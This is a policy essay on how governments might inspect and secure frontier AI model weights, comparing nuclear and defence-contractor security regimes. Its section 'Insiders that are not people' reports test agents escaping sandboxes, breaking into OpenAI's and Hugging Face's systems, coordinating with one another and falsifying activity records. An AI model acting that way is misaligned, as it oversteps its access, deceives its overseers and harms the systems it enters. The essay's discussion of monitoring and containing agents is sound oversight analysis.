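Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 is the 2026 federal measure aimed most directly at theft. It directed the Defense and Energy Departments, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to form partnerships with "willing" companies by 3 October to help secure the most advanced American AI. The agencies could share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, take part in mock attacks and strengthen the physical and cyber security of data centres. By early December, no agreement under this section appeared to be public, though agencies may have signed some in private.

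Officials in such a partnership could visit a data centre if the developer invited them. As with the IAEA's advisory missions, the developer might be frank with the officials, but they could not compel it to let them in or to fix any problems they found.

The federal framework for reviewing models before release has a different aim. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* says the executive order of 2 June requires officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner noted that in October outsiders still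 did not know which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it.

The NSA plays a leading role in the testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The public details of the framework concern what a model can do, so a model could pass every test while its weights sat on an unprotected server.

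The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, but a developer may still find it hard to refuse a government request. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for permission to launch it widely. The Center for American Progress concludes that the system is voluntary only in name. An official who asked to see OpenAI's data centres in those two weeks might well have got in, but the public would not have learned what she found.

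At the end of September, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). A board committee at each company should meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance with the accord.

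The auditors' announced task is to monitor the models, and the controls should stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That overlaps a little with weight security, since an AI agent that can get into the wrong server might be able to copy the weights, but it does not cover a bribed administrator or a foreign hacker. Each company could add weight security to its auditor's contract at little extra cost, though an auditor a company hires will usually see only what the company agreed to show.

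Anthropic has gone further with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, by giving it "employee-like access" with some exclusions. The phrase closely resembles the NRC's rule for inspectors at power plants. But the NRC's inspectors have their access by law, whereas Anthropic could presumably withdraw METR's. The access would help with weight security only if METR could examine server permissions and outgoing traffic as well as the models. A developer has good reason to keep most outsiders away from such sensitive systems.

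The government's testing centre is poorly placed to take on more work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, since renamed, has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and has stopped publishing its research, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The 40-person inspectorate costed earlier would need about $14 million for weight security alone. Two former officials also said the White House had asked the centre to report informally to a White House office, which would worry a developer in a political dispute with the president.

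### State laws

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased model weights. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, so a developer that broke its published commitments could be fined. The law does not provide for inspections to check whether developers keep those commitments.

Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits, in which an auditor could compare a developer's published promises with its records. How much an audit helps protect model weights depends on whether the auditor must test the security measures at the data centres or can rely on documents.

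These laws may not last in their present form. OpenAI has proposed that Congress copy state laws such as those of California and Illinois into federal law and stop the states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). One national rule would be easier to follow than several state rules. But if the federal law only required developers to publish plans, states could not add a right of entry for inspectors.

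| Measure | Does it cover weight security? | May anyone enter and look? |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence authorisation act for 2026** | Yes, for AI that the Defense Department acquires | Only if the contract terms allow it |
| **NSPM-11, section 4(c)** | Yes | Yes, if the company invites officials |
| **Commerce's letter of 12 June** | Only by limiting which foreigners could receive the models | No |
| **Federal review framework** | Unknown, but the public parts concern cyber abilities | Unknown |
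| **White House accord** | Not directly | An auditor the company hires, on terms the company agrees |
| **Illinois's SB 315** | Only if the audit extends to the developer's security | An outside auditor, as far as the audit requires |
| **METR's access at Anthropic** | Only if the exclusions leave room for it | Yes, with Anthropic's permission |

### A licence to hold weights

Congress could require companies to have a licence to hold the weights of the most capable models. To get one, a developer would have to submit a security plan and agree to admit inspectors and to disconnect an unsafe server when ordered. Licensing is the only possible power that would cover every developer and could give inspectors all the access they need.

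The law should license whoever holds the weights. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. That makes sense for security, because the same administrators and networks usually protect all of a developer's models. The example developer would not need a new licence for each new model. But its landlord also holds a copy of the weights, so the landlord would need a licence too.

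Under a licence for weights, the inspectorate could refuse to let a developer store them in an unsafe building without having any say over what the developer releases or who may use it. Much of the American debate is about release. Two days before the letter of 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of models in four areas, none of which is theft of the weights. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the four as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

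Congress might prefer a lighter law that imposes a security duty on anyone who holds certain weights and gives inspectors a right of entry, without requiring a licence first. Britain's Regulation 22 works much like this for companies with sensitive nuclear information. Such a law would be quicker to set up, and an overworked inspectorate could not delay a new model by failing to approve a plan. But a careless company could start training a dangerous model before anyone had checked its defences.

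Either law would have to deal with the warrant rule, most simply by letting inspectors apply to a judge for a warrant when a developer refuses entry. Under *Barlow's*, inspectors would have to show that they had chosen the site under a neutral plan, such as one visit to every licence holder a year, but they would not need evidence that the developer had broken the law. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so inspectors could still make surprise visits.

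The greater obstacle is getting Congress to agree on which models to cover and who should inspect them. The administration has also repeatedly and publicly rejected mandatory licensing, although the events of June suggest that it is willing to restrict a model.

### Security powers and speech

An official who can shut down a developer's servers for security reasons can also threaten to do so for other reasons. She might dislike the model's answers about the president, or want the company to drop its limits on military use. She need not make the threat explicit, because a company that depends on her approval will try to guess what she wants.

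The events of 2026 make this a serious objection. A judge found strong signs that the government had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation. The government then imposed the export controls, even though, according to the think tank CEPA, American and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever someone reports a flaw in a model. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to models' outputs, or let one political party use a new model before the other.

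Supporters of legislation can answer that these things happened, or became possible, without a law on AI security. Without one, officials would still have export letters, contracts and private requests, all of which are hard to challenge. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. The Center for American Progress is highly critical of the president but still thinks the government may need the power to restrict a model temporarily, as long as it must disclose any use of that power and courts can review it.

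This is the better argument, but it depends on how Congress writes the law. The June letter also rested on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act, which gives officials broad powers over technology and exempts most of their decisions from the usual judicial review. A law on weights that copied those terms would give officials another power to use against the company without making the company better able to defend itself.

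A narrow law would let inspectors examine the copies of the weights, the machines and buildings that hold them, the people and programs with access, and the records of outgoing data. It would bar them from ordering changes to a model's answers. Inspectors would need to know how much data left a server and where it went, but would not normally need to read customers' conversations. If they had to open a suspicious transfer, they could ask a judge for permission first.

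Some security orders will unavoidably affect the developer's product. If the example developer had to disconnect one of its three data centres, many customers would lose the service for a while, whatever the inspector's motive. The law could require her to identify the security fault in writing and choose the least disruptive remedy that would work. The order could expire after 14 days unless a court extended it. A court should be able to hear the developer's challenge within a day or two, because a long suspension could ruin the company even if it later won its case.

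Even a well-written law would leave the older powers in place, so an official who could not get what she wanted from the inspectorate could still ask Commerce to send another letter. To prevent this, Congress would need to limit those powers in the same law, for example by requiring Commerce to publish any order against a model and defend it in court.

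## Does the argument from precedent hold?

Many people who want governments to inspect AI developers cite inspections of defence contractors and nuclear sites as precedents. Arnold (2025), a political scientist, compares leading developers to "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an essay in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks. He notes that the United States already takes strict precautions with nuclear facilities and cyberweapons.

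Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. The states that try to steal classified and nuclear assets also try to steal model weights.
2. Inspection has made those assets safer than they would otherwise have been.
3. The conditions that make inspection work exist at AI developers, or governments and developers can create them.
4. The cost is acceptable.

Someone who rejects one of these could still favour inspection for other reasons, but could not rest the case on precedent.

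### Do the same states want weights?

Arnold cites a former FBI director, who said the bureau was opening a new counterintelligence case related to China every 12 hours. He also cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which judged that Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets at American developers, including weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to the Reuters article carried by NDTV.

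None of this evidence shows a state stealing frontier weights. Gladstone's claim is a judgement of probability, and the Google case involved documents rather than weights. A sceptic can add that a state could more easily distil the model, hire the people who built it, or wait for someone to publish a similar one.

The lack of a public case is weak evidence, though, because the experts RAND interviewed said most top-tier attacks they knew of had never become public. Waiting for proof would also be risky. Nevo, who was lead author on RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that if American security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from being able to protect them.

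The premise fits classified information better than nuclear material. States that wanted a bomb have mostly made their own plutonium or enriched uranium, and reactor guards prepare for terrorists. Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that nuclear weapons are so well protected that building one is more cost-effective than stealing one. But training a frontier model is very expensive and copying its weights costs almost nothing, so a state that can afford to train its own model may still prefer to steal one.

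### Does inspection prevent theft?

Researchers cannot measure what inspection achieves by comparing inspected companies with similar uninspected ones, because no such uninspected companies exist. A company must accept inspection to store classified information or, in countries with nuclear regulators, to hold plutonium. The contractors that lost unclassified files to China are a poor substitute for a comparison group because their networks also had weaker rules.

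Comparing thefts before and after inspection began does not help much either. The NISP replaced older programmes in 1993, so that year does not mark the start of inspection. Spies also now have ways of stealing files that hardly existed then.

Secrecy makes the record even harder to interpret. A government may hide its successes as well as its losses, because announcing that it caught a spy would show the spy's employer what went wrong. The record also omits spies who looked at a company's defences and gave up, since they leave no trace.

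Suppose that without inspection a group of companies would suffer ten thefts a year and notice 20 per cent of them. Inspection halves thefts to five, but it also improves the companies' logs, so they notice 60 per cent. Known thefts rise from two to three. Someone who saw only those figures might conclude that inspection had increased theft.

Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, cites nuclear weapons as a security success. Plenty of people would like to destroy San Francisco or New York, but nobody has done so with a stolen bomb. He credits large investments in security, including American help to secure Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union collapsed. This is good evidence that security can work, but it reflects guards, vaults, locks and diplomacy together, and nobody can isolate what the inspectors contributed.

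He also lists failures. Intruders stole the US government's vetting files, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz even though Iran had taken serious steps to protect it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is also a warning about relying on secrecy. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* points out that the project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

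The best evidence for the second premise is about security faults rather than thefts. Outside auditors found missing safeguards at American health organisations and defence contractors that had vouched for their own security, and mock attackers still sometimes beat the guards at nuclear plants. It is reasonable to infer that correcting those faults would prevent some thefts, though nobody can say how many.

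An AI inspectorate could collect better evidence if it started early. It could stage a mock theft at every developer before the first inspection, begin inspecting half of them, and repeat the mock thefts a year later before inspecting the rest. With only ten developers, this comparison would detect only a very large effect, but the NISP has never published evidence even that strong.

### Are the conditions right?

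Inspection suits organisations that change slowly and keep their secrets apart from the outside world. The table compares five conditions.

| Condition | Cleared contractor | Nuclear site | AI developer | Can it be created? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow change** | Contracts often last for years | Buildings and material last for decades | The example developer finishes three important models a year | Partly, by approving machines and procedures that serve several models |
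| **Few users** | Cleared staff who need the information | Staff who work with the material | Perhaps millions of customers, though very few need the file | Yes, if everyone else reaches the model through a guarded service |
| **No internet connection** | Separate networks for classified work | Nobody can send plutonium over a network | Customers use the model over the internet | Only for models the developer does not sell online |
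| **Control of the premises** | A company needs approval to store secrets | The licence holder controls the site | A landlord may own the servers | Yes, by regulating the landlord too |
| **A settled rulebook** | The NISPOM | National rules, with IAEA recommendations since 1972 | Draft standards | Yes, but it will take time |

The internet connection is the hardest to deal with. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Nevo says "there's not a reliable way to connect something to the internet" and be sure nobody can extract the weights. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work.) The article notes that researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

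Brundage is more hopeful because almost nobody who uses a model needs to read its weights, including most of the developer's own researchers. A developer could therefore keep the file in the digital equivalent of a deep vault and let only approved kinds of data in and out. He compares weights to the private keys that secure online payments, which their owners routinely keep safe even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief.

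The comparison with cryptographic keys is encouraging but incomplete. Nevo points out that cryptographers know, after decades of trial and error, that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable experience with weights. A power station's customers can use its electricity without learning anything about the fuel, but every answer from a model contains a little information about the model. An inspector could therefore check that only answers leave the system, but could not promise that those answers reveal nothing useful about the weights.

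Work on the rulebook is progressing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for RAND's highest security level. More than 50 people are contributing to the wider effort, including decision-makers at AI developers and operators of data centres, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Developers are probably a long way from meeting such a standard, and an inspectorate that enforced SL5 now would have to fail them all. In a talk called *Security*, one of the standard's lead authors estimated that most frontier developers had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4.

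The tools around the models also change constantly. Three people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as sandboxes (closed-off test environments). They also said that employees often modified these tools and did not always test the changes for security problems. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly. A nuclear operator that altered its containment in this way would be in serious trouble with its regulator.

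### Insiders that are not people

Governments wrote the rules for contractors and nuclear sites with human insiders in mind. But AI developers now let AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, work inside their systems.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in sandboxes that it meant to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents, without being told to, got round those controls and broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

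OpenAI's account does not mention theft of weights. But agents eventually gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters, and a weight thief would want the same kind of access. As at Y-12, people had seen warning signs without connecting them. One OpenAI team noticed unauthorised activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident in early July did not understand its significance.

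It is hard to say what "clearing" an AI agent as an insider would mean. Adjudicators judge people by their records and ties, and the threat of prison deters those they clear from breaking the rules. An agent has no debts or foreign relatives to examine, and it cannot be imprisoned. The closest equivalent would be to test how a model behaves and then approve it for particular work.

That approval would have to cover the model's instructions and the software around it as well as the model. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran in the set-up it uses for ChatGPT customers. Changing the set-up could therefore make an approved agent dangerous, so the approval should lapse whenever the developer does so.

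Monitoring an approved agent would also be difficult. Continuous vetting relies on accurate records, but METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the agents' activity records that it examined. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand very long records, so they had to leave much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

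A two-person rule also works less well when both approvers are copies of the same model. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights. If two agents act independently, the chance that both try is 1 in a million. If the second has a 50% chance of joining when the first tries, the chance that both try is 1 in 2,000. The July incident suggests that agents can influence one another in this way, although some refused to join in. One of the two approvals for copying weights should therefore always come from a human.

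The escort that secure sites give to visitors without clearance is a better model than clearance itself. The agent would have no permission to read the weight file, a separate system would watch everything it did, and a person could stop it. OpenAI has moved in this direction and now requires its more capable models' written reasoning to be monitored whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

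Thirty minutes would be too long if an agent had gained access to the weights. At one gigabit per second, 225 gigabytes could leave the example developer in that time, nearly half of a file compressed to 500 gigabytes. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, and an inspector should ask for this wherever an agent works near the weights.

### What strict security would cost

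Inspection would be cheap, at about $14 million a year for the inspectorate costed earlier. Meeting a strict standard would cost far more, and the proposals differ mainly in who would have to meet it and when.

Arnold would divide models into tiers based on such things as their ability to plan and act by themselves. The government would leave low-risk models alone. Developers of intermediate ones would have to disclose safety tests and keep the weights secret. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centres, staff with security clearances, and a new classification system that treats both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He would have the government share the expense as an investment in the companies.

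Nevo proposes a national programme, lasting two to three years, to develop the means to reach SL5 without requiring anyone to use them at once. The government would first build small pilot facilities that run models but do not train them, and then full-scale data centres that it would own and operate with private partners. He puts the cost of the full-scale centres at tens of billions of dollars. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them every three months. One advantage of the plan is that the country would not have to start from nothing when it decided a model needed protecting.

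Opponents worry more about time than money. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. Brundage, who favours guarding weights, agrees that no company could accept a measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Nevo replied that only small groups working directly with the weights would face the strictest rules.

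*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends a cheaper option, which is to strengthen protection only for internal models that pose more risk than the developer's best public one. At the example developer, this might apply to one model at a time, for the months between training and release. But it would do little for a model that remained dangerous to steal after its release.

The competitive objection also provides a reason for inspection that does not depend on precedent. AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks developers' safety practices, notes that a company would fall behind if it were the only one to adopt SL5, and that companies can't easily prove to one another how secure they are. Each will therefore suspect that the others are neglecting security. An inspector who visits all of them could establish whether they are, without revealing any company's defences to its rivals. Inspection would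 help only with domestic competition, because foreign developers would still be free to go faster.

### Is a four-month lead worth protecting?

Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch's index of general ability, the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A critic might ask why developers should slow down to protect a model's weights if anyone can download a similar model four months later.

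The answer depends on how much security would slow developers down. Suppose that the example developer has a four-month lead if its rivals can't steal its weights and no lead if they can. Suppose also that security slows the developer but not its rivals.

| Slowdown caused by security | Lead lost each year | Time until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 0.6 months | 6 years 8 months |
| **10%** | 1.2 months | 3 years 4 months |
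| **33%** | 4 months | 1 year |
| **50%** | 6 months | 8 months |

On these assumptions, modest security is worthwhile, but very disruptive security would slow the developer enough to cancel the benefit within a year. The case for security is weaker if theft is uncertain. If rivals would manage to steal only one model in four, the unprotected developer would lead by three months on average, so security would add one month, and a 10 per cent slowdown would cancel that gain in ten months. However, some rivals advance partly by imitating the leader, and they would slow down when it did. The decision depends most on how much strict security slows research, and nobody has published a measurement of that.

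Four months may also understate what a thief gains. It is an average for general ability, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber abilities at six to seven months. A thief could also take a model before its release. The AI Futures Project guesses that three to nine months typically pass between a new ability's first appearance inside a company and its announcement. If that is right, a thief who copied the weights when the ability first appeared could have them 7 to 13 months before an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

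A short lead is valuable if somebody uses it. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the gap in cyber abilities as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. A theft on the first day would take that time away, possibly without the defenders knowing. AI Lab Watch argues that a developer whose models rivals can steal at once can't pause to make them safer without being overtaken. But if a developer used its protected lead only to go faster, the public would get little in return for the expense of protecting it.

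### Secrecy and oversight

The AI Futures Project objects to secrecy itself. It fears that a few dozen people inside a company would have to judge whether a very powerful model was safe, and that company leaders and a few officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Outsiders could not correct their mistakes or stop them from using the model to gain power. Rival governments would probably learn about the model through spying, so secrecy would mainly keep the public from knowing about it.

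This is a strong objection to Arnold's high-risk tier, in which even the methods would be state secrets. Arnold has written at length about the harms of government secrecy and says he values transparency, but he thinks disclosure can't stop a spy. The objection is much weaker against guarding the weights alone. The AI Futures Project itself wants to keep weights away from terrorists while companies publish what their best models can do and explain why they consider them safe.

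It also calls for at least ten thousand outside researchers to have monitored access to companies' internal models. They would send queries without having access to the weights file, so the number of people who could read the weights at the example developer need not rise above 20. But a rival could hijack any of the new accounts to distil the model. The developer would have to watch those accounts closely, and an inspector should check that it does, without using the risk as a reason to keep the researchers out.
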